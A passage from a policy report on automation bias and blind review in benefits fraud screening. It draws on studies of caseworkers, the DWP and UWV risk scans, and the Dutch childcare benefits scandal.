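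The advisers were therefore too trusting on some questions and too sceptical on others, because they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Telling them to be more critical of the chatbot might have prevented some errors on easy questions but caused more errors on hard ones.

The advisers in the test had little to check a suggestion against, because the researchers had asked them not to search online or use other tools, and there was no client to phone. They were more like HMRC's temporary staff, who had a travel match and no payroll record, than Allegheny's screeners, who could open the original file. This may explain why wrong advice did so much more harm in the test than in Allegheny, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

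Officials' own accounts are more reassuring. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public-sector staff who used algorithmic tools in their decisions. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. The interviews are useful for learning how staff understand their work, but officials who defer without noticing won't report it, and those who notice may not want to admit it.

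In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a Colorado trial of a language model that suggested follow-up questions for officials deciding unemployment claims. The officials rated it highly, but they worked no better or faster than a control group handling the same kind of cases. The tool may have made work more consistent across officials. Officials who misjudge whether a tool helps them may also misjudge how much it influences their decisions.

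### Biased advice and the reviewer's own preferences

The largest recent experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

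One group decided without AI recommendations. The second received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the third from a "fair" AI that left both out. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. In its first summary of the results, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers had "largely ignored AI advice".

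That is a fair description of the 55%, but the advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

A weak influence can do this if it always pushes the same way. Suppose an AI changes only 5 decisions in every 100, but always in favour of men. Over 1,000 decisions, men get 50 jobs that would otherwise have gone to women. Random mistakes by the reviewers won't cancel this out. A benefits agency faces the same problem if its risk scores run slightly too high for one group of claimants, even if its caseworkers give the scores little weight.

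The experiment also tests for selective adherence. The professionals stated at the start which kinds of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour those applicants, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But these preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no AI, so the advice doesn't seem to have strengthened anyone's prejudices. Some choices based on those preferences were bound to match the AI's recommendations.

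This is a reason to be careful with the term. A caseworker who upholds more of the flags on foreign surnames might have refused as many of those claims without a score. Researchers can separate selective use of the score from prejudice only by comparing these decisions with ones made without a score, as the Joint Research Centre did.

Following advice selectively can be reasonable. *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested whether police officers defer to an AI recommendation or trust it only when it matches their own professional judgement, and found that they trusted recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. When an experienced officer and a computer disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so some loss of trust in the computer is justified. Selective trust becomes a problem when the officer's first impression is poor, because the computer's agreement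 then makes a bad judgement feel confirmed.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often went along with the AI's bias when it suited the organisation's aims. In interviews after the experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. Caseworkers may also go along with an AI's bias if their fraud team counts detected fraud as success, although the experiment did not include such a team.

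### What raises or lowers deference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. There are some numbers on expertise and accountability, but fewer on workload and training.

Expertise seems to reduce deference to wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the item was easy and the advice wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The estimates adjust for performance in practice rounds, so the gap does not simply reflect the cadets' skill at the task. Attitudes to AI and knowledge of it made no detectable difference either. The cadets' training or the way the academy selects them may explain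 the gap. The study did not randomly assign people to the academy, so it can't show that training officials would reduce their errors by a similar amount.

Expertise in the work is probably more useful than general instruction about AI. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills describe training that used examples where the score should not decide the case. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history, while a child with a long history should not get one if the new allegation doesn't legally amount to abuse or neglect. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the score only summarised history. Every team had this training, so the trial doesn't show how much it contributed. Team members also made decisions together, and the tool narrowed disparities between groups of children more in larger teams.

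In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a study of how social service practitioners would use AI, one participant feared that junior workers would not recognise poor advice and would be misled by it. Another thought that supervisors should keep reminding junior staff not to be "married to" the AI's assessment. These are opinions, not measurements, but they fit the Allegheny case, where the screeners who caught errors had learned the job without a score.

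Earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people relied less on automation when they had to answer to others for their decisions. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on how workers' concern for their image affects their use of AI, found a similar effect. In an image-recognition task, workers whose image was at stake accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations than the control group. Lower reliance can help or harm decisions, since someone who wants to look independent may reject good advice along with bad.

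In a benefits office, the risk of being blamed for overruling the computer probably makes workers more likely to defer to it. One practitioner in *Empowering Social Service with AI* pointed out that it would eventually be clear that the worker had gone against the tool's recommendation. Requiring a written reason for every decision, whether or not it follows the flag, would take time, but it would at least make agreeing no easier than disagreeing.

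Recent evidence is weakest on workload, although workload may matter most in practice. The link between time pressure and overreliance rests on older studies, many of them of pilots and medical staff, and none of the experiments described here varied how many cases people handled. The closest evidence comes from the test of SNAP advisers, 37% of whom failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept these advisers in the results because distraction is a normal part of the job. Those who failed were somewhat less accurate than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A useful follow-up would compare caseworkers who have five minutes for each file with others who have an hour.

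### Why a low override rate doesn't prove deference

Until 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the assigned profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Critics of automated decisions often cite this figure as proof that the human check was a formality.

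They may be right, because a rate that low is at least a good reason to investigate. But the figure doesn't measure how many profiles were unsuitable. Conscientious staff would have had little to change if nearly all were suitable, but if a fifth were not, staff missed almost all of the errors.

A higher override rate can also mislead, because it does not show whether officials overrode the right recommendations. Suppose two officials each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5%. The first reads every file and overrides the 50 wrong ones. The second feels that she ought to disagree now and then, and overrides 50 at random. On average, she will correct two or three errors and override 47 or 48 good recommendations.

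The right rate also depends on what the system recommends. In the earlier example of a fraud system, 94% of flagged claims were honest. A careful caseworker there should clear about 94 of every 100 flags. One who cleared only half would wrongly refuse many honest people, even though overruling the system half the time sounds independent. She might be deferring to the score, or she might have read the files closely and found fault with untidy paperwork.

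The most useful figures are separate override rates for correct and wrong advice. An agency can calculate these rates only if it can independently determine which advice was wrong. Allegheny County could calculate them because a software fault had changed the scores and its staff could later recalculate the scores.

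## How does hiding the reason for a flag protect a caseworker's judgement?

A caseworker can't defer to a risk score they haven't seen. In blind review, the agency therefore withholds the score, the reasons for the flag or the source of the referral, and the caseworker decides from the evidence in the file. DWP and UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, both review some claims this way.

Neither agency seems to have published a test of whether hiding the reason for a flag works. The case for blind review therefore depends on calculations of how much suspicion a flag justifies and on experiments with fingerprint examiners.

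### What an agency can hide

Suppose the system flagged the woman with the cleaning job because her bank account is only two months old. Her caseworker might see a score of 87 out of 100, the words "new bank account", and a note that a model made the referral. Even without seeing any of these, the caseworker might know that the system had flagged her claim.

If the agency hides the score, the caseworker can't treat a score of 87 as settling the case, or judge a claim that scored 87 more harshly than one that scored 70. But if the flag still shows a reason, such as "new bank account", the caseworker knows what to suspect.

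If the agency hides the reasons, nothing prompts the caseworker to go straight to the bank details, and they are more likely to give the payslip and tenancy agreement equal attention. The account is still in the file, though, and the caseworker may find it suspicious anyway.

Hiding the model's role keeps caseworkers from trusting a flag because it came from a computer. But they may assume instead that a colleague doubted the claim, which would also influence them, perhaps more strongly. In the Dutch school board experiment, civil servants followed a score more often when they thought human experts had produced it.

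Hiding whether the system flagged a claim at all is harder. If the queue contains only flagged claims, the caseworker knows that each one was flagged. The agency therefore has to mix in random control claims that look the same as the flagged ones. If only the flagged files show a score or a reason, caseworkers can easily tell the two groups apart, so the agency also has to hide the scores and reasons or invent them for the random claims.

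### Universal Credit advances

New Universal Credit claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, so many ask for an advance, which they repay from later benefit payments. In 2024-25, DWP paid new claimants 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

When a claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends data from the claim to the model for scoring. If the score is above the threshold, DWP pauses the payment and immediately refers the request to an employee. DWP can approve other requests automatically, although its further fraud controls may stop them.

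According to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), caseworkers do not receive the risk rating and do not know that a model made the referral. DWP also sends them a control group of benefit requests. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud detection. It describes the controls as random samples that the model had not scored as high risk, which DWP sends to caseworkers without their knowledge to check accuracy.

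The employee reviews the available information, may ask the claimant for more, and approves or declines the request. A claimant who is turned down can appeal or ask again. DWP decides separately whether the claimant is entitled to Universal Credit. The National Audit Office explains that DWP then feeds the outcomes back into the model.

Hiding the score also protects the model's training data. If employees declined requests because the scores were high, DWP would retrain the model on those refusals as though they were confirmed frauds.

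DWP has not published what share of referrals are control requests, or said whether employees see any reason for a referral. They probably don't see the model's reasons, because these would reveal that a model was involved. DWP could still attach a general instruction, such as "check identity", to every referral.

### The Dutch unemployment scans

UWV pays unemployment benefit (WW). People who lost their job through their own fault, for example by resigning without good reason, are not normally entitled to it. Since August 2022, UWV has used a risk scan to look for such cases among new applications.

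The Dutch government's public algorithm register describes this approach in its February 2025 entry for UWV's *Risk scan of Negligent Unemployment*, which combines data on earlier benefit claims, employment history and the current application. UWV gives the high-risk applications to its staff for a closer look and always adds some chosen at random. Staff don't know which are which, and they decide for themselves whether the applicant was at fault. The scan was still in use in spring 2026, according to UWV's list of its algorithms, *Employee Insurance Agency*.

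The random share is 30%, but the entry's English text, a machine translation, does not make clear what this is a share of. It could mean 30% of the queue, or 30 random applications for every 100 flagged, which would be 23% of the queue. It could also mean 30% of all applications, but then random files would far outnumber flagged ones, and UWV built the scan to avoid checking everyone.

The last reading is the most likely, because UWV used that split in another scan, which looked for people staying abroad while claiming unemployment benefit. The social affairs minister, Karien van Gennip, told parliament in written answers that 70% of the cases offered to staff came from the scan and 30% from a random sample of people on the benefit (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz, Warmerdam (beiden D66) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, 2023). UWV developed both scans after a fraud scandal in 2018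 and ran them on shared infrastructure, so it probably uses the same proportions in both.

Van Gennip also explained that staff investigated these cases without knowing which risk features were present or whether a case came from the scan. UWV's board paper *Risicoscan verblijf buitenland* (2023) confirms that they did not know the score. UWV stopped the scan in February 2023 because it used internet addresses collected through cookies without people's consent, a problem unrelated to the blinding.

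For the culpable unemployment scan, UWV has published only that staff can't tell flagged applications from random ones. It very probably hides the reasons as well, since staff who saw a reason would know the application had been flagged.

| Does the caseworker know... | UK advances model | UWV culpable unemployment scan | UWV residence abroad scan (stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the risk score? | No | Not stated | No |
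| the reasons? | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| that a model made the referral? | No | Not for any given file | Not for any given file |
| whether the system flagged the claim? | No | No | No |

Other Dutch agencies differ in how much they tell caseworkers. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with staff at 11 public bodies that use automated risk selection. In some, caseworkers know the decision tree that selected a case, while in others managers withhold it so that caseworkers can judge without prejudice. One body, whose tool selects people for extra help rather than for a fraud check, also hides from its advisers the score and which clients it added at random.

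### Counting the same evidence twice

Blind review could prevent a mistake that even a careful caseworker can make. Suppose the agency in the earlier example flags every claim with a bank account less than three months old, and no others. Of its 100,000 claims, 5,000 have a new account, and 300 of these are fraudulent. A new account therefore raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 6%.

A caseworker opens a flagged file, knowing that 6% of flagged claims are fraudulent. They notice a new bank account and become more suspicious. But the system flagged the file because of that account, so the 6% already reflects it, and the caseworker has counted the same evidence twice.

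The size of the mistake is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that a claim is fraudulent divided by the chance that it is honest. Before the flag, the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. New accounts appear in 15% of fraudulent claims (300 out of 2,000) and 4.8% of honest ones (4,700 out of 98,000), so they are 3.13 times as common among fraudulent claims. Multiplying the odds by 3.13 gives 0.064, a probability of 6%. Counting the new account a second time multiplies the odds by 3.13 again, which gives 0.20, or about 17%.

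Across the 5,000 flagged claims, this caseworker would expect about 830 frauds instead of 300. If they also treated the high score as a separate sign of fraud, even though it reflects only the new account, they would estimate the chance of fraud at 38%.

The mistake is usually smaller with a real model, because most models combine many details and a caseworker will notice only some of them. Evidence that the system never had deserves its full weight. If the payslip turns out to be forged, the caseworker should be much more suspicious, whatever the score was.

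Hiding only the reasons does not solve the problem, because a caseworker who knows that the system flagged the claim, but not why, can't tell which oddities in the file the flag already reflects. Showing the reason might even help a careful caseworker, who would then know not to count an oddity such as a new account a second time.

Hiding the flag itself could prevent caseworkers from counting the same evidence twice. A caseworker who treats the file as an ordinary claim starts with a 2% chance of fraud, sees the new account, counts it once and arrives at the correct figure of 6%. But it is hard to persuade caseworkers that a file in a review queue is an ordinary claim.

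### How much do random claims reduce suspicion?

Adding random claims to a caseworker's queue makes little difference to how much fraud they should expect. If 6% of flagged claims and 2% of random ones are fraudulent, a queue of 700 flagged claims and 300 random ones would contain 48 frauds (42 flagged and 6 random). That is 4.8% of the queue, compared with 6% in a queue of flagged claims alone.

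A caseworker who knew these figures would have little reason to relax. If they started at 4.8% and then counted the new bank account again, they would still reach about 14%, instead of 17%.

If UWV's 30% instead means 30 random claims for every 100 flagged, the fraud rate would be 5.1%, which makes little difference. A better or worse system wouldn't change the conclusion much either, because replacing 30% of the queue can't remove more than 30% of the fraud in it. The agency would have to fill three-quarters of the queue with random claims to halve the rate from 6% to 3%.

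One official whom Drouen and colleagues interviewed gave a different reason for random checks. If a risk profile is very good, staff see only people who broke the rules and start to think that people in general tend to break them. Random files show them more people who did nothing wrong.

This argument is stronger for accurate systems. If 60% of flagged claims were fraudulent, adding the random claims would reduce the fraud rate in the queue to about 43%. In the example, however, 94% of flagged claims are honest, so caseworkers would see plenty of honest people without the random claims, although they might not recognise them as honest.

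Some caseworkers do overestimate how often flags are right. If a caseworker believed that 60% of flagged claims were fraudulent, learning about the random files would lead them to expect fraud in about 43% of the queue. Telling them the true figure of 6% would correct the belief much more effectively and take almost no effort.

If mixing in random claims protects judgement, it must do so mainly by removing cues. A caseworker who knows that the computer flagged a file can settle a doubtful case by assuming there was a reason for the flag. In a mixed queue, the file may have been picked at random. If the landlord shares the claimant's surname, for example, the caseworker has to ring him or find other evidence, because the file's presence in the queue no longer seems to settle the case.

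This works only if caseworkers know that some of the files are random. UWV relies on its staff knowing this, since it expects the random applications to keep them critical of the situations they investigate. DWP's caseworkers may know that there is a control group but not which requests are in it, or they may not know that it exists. If they don't know it exists, they have good reason to treat each referral as suspicious, and the control group does little to protect their judgement, though it would still help DWP measure the model's performance.

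### What forensic science adds

The best-known experiments on hiding information from experts come from fingerprint work. In a 2006 study, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not know this and thought the prints came from a notorious mistake, in which the FBI had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

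This study was tiny, and its hint was unusually strong because the examiners had in effect been told the answer. Dror and a colleague then tried more ordinary hints, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their old cases. They changed their conclusion on 4 of the 24 pairs with a hint and on 2 of the 24 without one. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

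A larger experiment from 2012 is closer to benefit work because the hint came from a computer. When police search a fingerprint database, the software lists possible matches, with the most similar prints at the top. Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners thousands of these lists during their normal work and secretly varied the position of the true match. The position affected how often examiners missed it. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. A high place on the list seems to have influenced them much as a high risk score might influence a caseworker.

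The evidence is mixed. In 2009 Glenn Langenburg and colleagues led some fingerprint specialists to believe that a famous examiner had already reached a conclusion. These specialists became more cautious and made fewer errors than a control group. Laypeople in a similar experiment were more easily misled. An agency may therefore benefit more from hiding a score if its reviewers are inexperienced.

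Forensic scientists have turned this research into a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records what they see before looking at the suspect's print. They can then revise their first analysis, within limits, but they must document the change. The procedure controls the order in which the examiner receives information, without permanently hiding anything they need.

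The general finding probably carries over to benefit work, because benefit files contain a lot of ambiguous evidence, such as the landlord's surname. But the size of the effect may be quite different, because a flag that is right 6% of the time is a much weaker hint than the Mayfield story.

The reason for a benefit flag often bears on entitlement, whereas a confession has no bearing on whether two prints match. An examiner therefore loses nothing by not hearing about a confession. But if the system flagged a claim because an employer reported wages that the claimant had not declared, the caseworker needs to know about the wages.

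For this reason, forensic practice supports delaying the reasons more than withholding them altogether. The woman's caseworker could first check her documents and record a provisional decision to pay. The system would then show that it had flagged the new bank account. The caseworker could ask for a statement from her previous account, make a final decision, and note whether the new information had changed the outcome. Neither DWP nor UWV describes a second stage like this.

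### The lack of a direct test

No published study seems to have compared benefit caseworkers who are shown why a claim was flagged with those who aren't. The closest experiments had mixed results. Seeing the score seemed to help in the Colorado child protection trial, while seeing a biased AI's advice led to discrimination in the European Commission's experiment. Hiding advice seems to help when the advice is bad and hurt when it is good, so results from one system may not apply to another.

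UWV's residence abroad scan provides some indirect evidence. Van Gennip told the Tweede Kamer that staff made an initial check of each case to decide whether it deserved further investigation. They selected cases from the scan four to five times as often as random cases, although they did not know which were which.

This is a good sign for the scan, because knowledge of the source could not have produced the difference. It doesn't show that hiding the source improved staff's judgement. To test that, UWV would have needed a second group of staff who knew the source. Of the 3,600 follow-up investigations UWV carried out on cases from the scan, only 13% led to a fine or a demand for repayment. Van Gennip gave no equivalent figure for the random cases, so it's unclear whether staff were picking out real violations or just found the same things suspicious as the scan did.

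Many of the organisations that Drouen and colleagues spoke to were sure that selecting a file does not affect the decision, because staff handle it like any other. The researchers did not examine how staff used the tools in practice, and the fingerprint experiments are a reason to doubt that professionals can tell when an expectation has influenced them.

A written safeguard may also not work as intended. In 2023 UWV's internal auditors examined a different scan, which is used to find people who may need help with their job applications. UWV's *Rapportage 1e tertaal 2023* (2023) records that the responsible team had not done the prescribed checks for bias in how staff used the scan, and did not know that these checks were its job.

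### How caseworkers can guess the source

A caseworker may work out where a file came from even if the agency hides the score, the reasons and the source. This is easiest when the system follows a simple rule. If it flags only claims with a new bank account, all 700 flagged files in the mixed queue will have one, but only about 15 of the 300 random files will. A caseworker who spotted the pattern could tell almost perfectly which files were random. They might then rush through the random files and treat the rest with as much suspicion as before.

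Caseworkers may still work out why a model flags certain claims, because they see hundreds of files and talk to one another, though this is harder when the model combines dozens of details. They may also learn from published information, such as UWV's register entry, which gives examples of the data its scan uses, including how often someone has claimed before and how long their longest job lasted. UWV keeps the full list secret because publishing it might affect the scan's results. This secrecy also makes it harder for caseworkers to guess why a claim was flagged.

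Caseworkers can also guess from their own first impression whether the scan flagged a case. If UWV's staff found scan cases worth investigating four to five times as often as random ones, about nine in ten of the cases they picked out from the 70/30 queue came from the scan. A caseworker who found something odd could therefore assume that the scan had selected the case and usually be right. The guess does no harm in itself, but the caseworker may then treat the presumed flag as further evidence and so count the same oddity twice after all.

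Other cues come from the way an agency organises its work. DWP pauses an advance when it refers the request, so the employee knows that something has stopped the payment. Currie and Spring describe another DWP team, the Enhanced Checking Service, which is in the part of the department that deals with fraud and debt and reviews new claims referred by data scans and by staff. Its staff know, without seeing a score, that a claim is under suspicion, and adding a few random claims is unlikely to change how they view the files they receive.

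An agency could test the blinding by asking caseworkers to guess, before they decide, whether each file was flagged or randomly selected. It should then compare how often they guess "flagged" for flagged files and for random ones. If the two rates are about the same, the source is well hidden. If caseworkers guess "flagged" for 90% of flagged files but only 30% of random ones, they can largely tell the two apart. The overall share of correct guesses would be misleading, because someone who guessed "flagged" every time would be right about 70% of the time.

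## What does a caseworker lose when reasons are withheld?

A caseworker who doesn't know why the system flagged a claim may check the wrong things, ask an honest claimant for unnecessary documents, and overlook a mistake in the data behind the flag. The Dutch benefits office withheld reasons from its caseworkers for more than six years, and many families were harmed, though the harm had several causes. But showing reasons doesn't always help. In experiments, an explanation helped people catch wrong advice when they could check it quickly, but otherwise mostly made the advice more convincing.

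### Knowing what to check

Suppose the system flagged the woman with the cleaning job for a different reason. She declared one job, but the agency has tax records showing that a second employer paid her £640 in March. A caseworker who isn't told this reads her payslip and tenancy agreement, finds both in order and pays her. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the file mentions the second employer.

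Suppose the second employer typed in the wrong tax reference, and the wages belong to someone else. A caseworker who knows about the record can ring the employer and clear the claim that day. A caseworker who knows only that the claim was flagged may ask for six months of bank statements, proof of identity and a letter from the landlord. None of these deals directly with the wages, and the woman can't dispute the wage record because she doesn't know it exists.

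Each extra document requested also makes an honest claimant more likely to fail the check. If any one document has a 5% chance of arriving late, incomplete or not at all, her chance of failing is 5% when she is asked for one document and 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) when she is asked for six, assuming that problems with each document occur independently. Among the 4,700 honest people flagged in the earlier example, the number failing the check would rise from 235 to about 1,245.

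The penalty for such slips can be severe. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch authorities could reclaim all of a family's childcare benefit over one missing signature on a contract with the childcare provider.

Reasons also help caseworkers find faults in the system. If one employer's payroll software sends bad data, it may produce 40 false flags in a month. Caseworkers who see the reasons will probably notice that the same employer keeps coming up. Without the reasons, they will clear 40 claims that look unrelated, and the bad data will keep producing flags.

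Finally, a caseworker who doesn't know why a claim was flagged can't tell the claimant. A parent who learns that airline records show her leaving for Spain in May, with no flight back, can send the ticket for her return ferry. Without that reason, she may have to answer dozens of questions to prove that she lives in the UK, as some parents did in HMRC's Child Benefit exercise.

Even when a caseworker knows the reason, the agency still has to pass it on to the claimant. *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) describes a Universal Credit claimant whose payments DWP suspended over a doubt about her right to live in the UK during an earlier period. DWP took six weeks to ask her for information. She replied within days, but six months after the suspension she still had no money, despite asking for news more than 30 times. Somebody at DWP had a specific question from the start, and the delay in asking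 it was an administrative failure that showing caseworkers the reasons would not have fixed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the benefits office works out the correct amount after the year ends. Parents who were paid too much must repay the difference. From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a self-learning model each month to pick out new applications and changes for childcare and rent benefit that were likely to contain mistakes.

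The model gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Caseworkers reviewed the highest-scoring ones, and the number they reviewed each month depended on how many staff were available.

Amnesty International reports that these caseworkers had no information about why a score was high. Its source is the Dutch data protection authority (AP), which had a written statement from the tax authority saying so. Alexandra van Huffelen, the minister responsible, told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) that the caseworkers did not know the score either.

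Withholding the reasons for flags in the Dutch childcare case looks like the blind review that UWV uses. UWV presents blind review as a safeguard, while Amnesty International criticises the childcare model as a "black box" that nobody could hold to account. Both views are reasonable because the two agencies withheld the reasons in very different circumstances.

UWV's staff know that some of their files are random, but the benefits office gave its supervision team the applications the model had ranked as riskiest. Van Huffelen wrote that staff also reviewed some randomly chosen applications, but described these as examples for training the model and did not mention mixing them into the same queue. Unless the office did mix them in, its caseworkers could assume that something was wrong with every file, without knowing what. They would then have had the suspicion that blind review is meant to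 remove, but not the information they needed to test it.

They may also have misunderstood what the suspicion was about. The model was originally meant to find applications with errors, many of them innocent. The Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, a parliamentary inquiry, found in its 2024 report that the authorities had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

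The hidden reasons included nationality, whose use AP ruled discriminatory. Until October 2018, the childcare model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. It counted dual nationals as Dutch if one of their nationalities was Dutch. Even so, Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.4 times those for other people in 2014 and 5.7 times in 2018. Other details the model used, such as income, probably contributed to this gap.

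A caseworker who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons might have objected, but another might have taken it as confirmation of the flag, since Amnesty International found that officials had called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". A caseworker who sees one file at a time also can't easily tell that a model selects one group far more often than another.

### How much harm did the missing reasons do?

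The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), later compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other kinds of check. It found no sign that caseworkers had treated the people selected by the model more harshly. They phoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the model's files, compared with 83 of the others.

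This offers limited reassurance because the office had considered the comparison files high risk too, and the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The researchers also chose fixed numbers of files for each outcome, so they couldn't compare how often caseworkers cut people's benefits. They recorded which steps caseworkers took but didn't judge whether the decisions were right. The study therefore can't show whether caseworkers would have decided better if they had known the reasons.

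Amnesty International describes parents who asked what was wrong with their application and received no answer. In the sample of childcare files from the model, however, 441 of the 448 letters asking for information made clear what the parent should send. Both accounts could be true. A letter can list the required documents clearly without explaining what the caseworker doubts, and these caseworkers did not know why the model had flagged the claims. Some of Amnesty International's evidence also concerns 232 families whom the authorities pursued through an investigation of their childcare agency, rather than through the model.

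The study's appendix suggests that many decisions did not depend on a caseworker's judgement of the evidence. It includes 100 childcare files flagged by the model where the office stopped the benefit. Caseworkers had asked for information in 92 of them and received no complete reply in 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88 cases. Some of these parents were probably not entitled to the money, but others may have missed or misunderstood the letter. Explaining why a claim was in doubt could not have changed how caseworkers read documents they never received, but it might have brought more replies.

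Caseworkers could also mark a claimant so that every later change went to manual review. Where the office had stopped childcare benefit, they did this in 91 of 100 files from the model, compared with 51 of 100 from the other checks. Perhaps caseworkers who couldn't identify the problem preferred to keep watching the claimant, although the two groups of files may have differed in other ways. Across all outcomes, the gap was smaller (39% compared with 31%), and the marks rarely led to another request for evidence.

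The system was also harmful because the law was strict, the office sometimes lost people's documents, and its fraud work had to recover enough money to pay for itself. Amnesty International also reports that the office suspended a family's payments as soon as the family was selected, but according to official accounts, existing payments continued while the office held back new benefits and increases, sometimes for months. Hiding the reasons didn't cause all of this, but it left caseworkers less able to correct the model's mistakes.

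The office itself concluded that caseworkers should know more. In 2021 it tested a replacement on 500 applications for rent benefit. Staff chose simple signs that an applicant might need help, such as three quick changes to the rent, which could mean the person didn't know which figure to enter. The caseworker knew why the system had picked the application and told the applicant. By the end of 2024 the office was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit but had not yet put the model into regular use.

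### Do explanations help people spot wrong advice?

People who are shown the reasons for a flag often don't use them to check it, though the argument for showing reasons depends on their doing so. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave about 1,600 online workers help from an AI roughly as accurate as they were. The workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the AI.

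People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanations brought no further improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

For a benefits agency, this would be worse than no improvement. Suppose that showing reasons makes caseworkers 5 percentage points more likely to uphold any flag, right or wrong. Because most flags in the earlier example are wrong, caseworkers would catch 15 more of the 300 fraudulent claims but wrongly refuse 235 more of the 4,700 honest ones.

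Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations do help under some conditions. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out themselves. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, accepting the AI's answer saved effort. An easily checked explanation, such as a line drawn along the suggested route, made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because they could quickly see whether the line crossed a wall. Explanations that were harder to check helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

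The two results are compatible because one kind of explanation is easier to check than the other. A reader can see at once that a line through a wall is wrong, but highlighting the word "delicious" in a beer review doesn't show whether the whole review is positive, so the reader still has to read it.

A 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues supports this distinction. In it, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. But they relied less on incorrect answers when they had something to check, either the model's sources or a contradiction in its explanation. Better language models haven't removed the problem that Bansal and colleagues found, since a fluent explanation can still persuade people of something false.

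None of these experiments involved benefit caseworkers, but the reasons for benefit flags differ in much the same way. "A second employer reported wages of £640 in March" is like the line through the maze, because one phone call can show that it is wrong. "New bank account, short tenancy, low income" is more like the highlighted words. The caseworker can confirm all three facts in a minute and still not know whether the claim is fraudulent, and, worse, confirming them may feel like confirming the suspicion.

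### Deciding before seeing the advice

An agency can also follow the forensic examiners and show caseworkers the reasons only after they have made a provisional decision. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in meals by replacing ingredients, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either had to decide first, had to wait for the suggestion, or had to click to ask for it.

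The designs that made people stop and think reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that judges a new screen by whether its staff like it could easily choose the wrong one. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard about problems.

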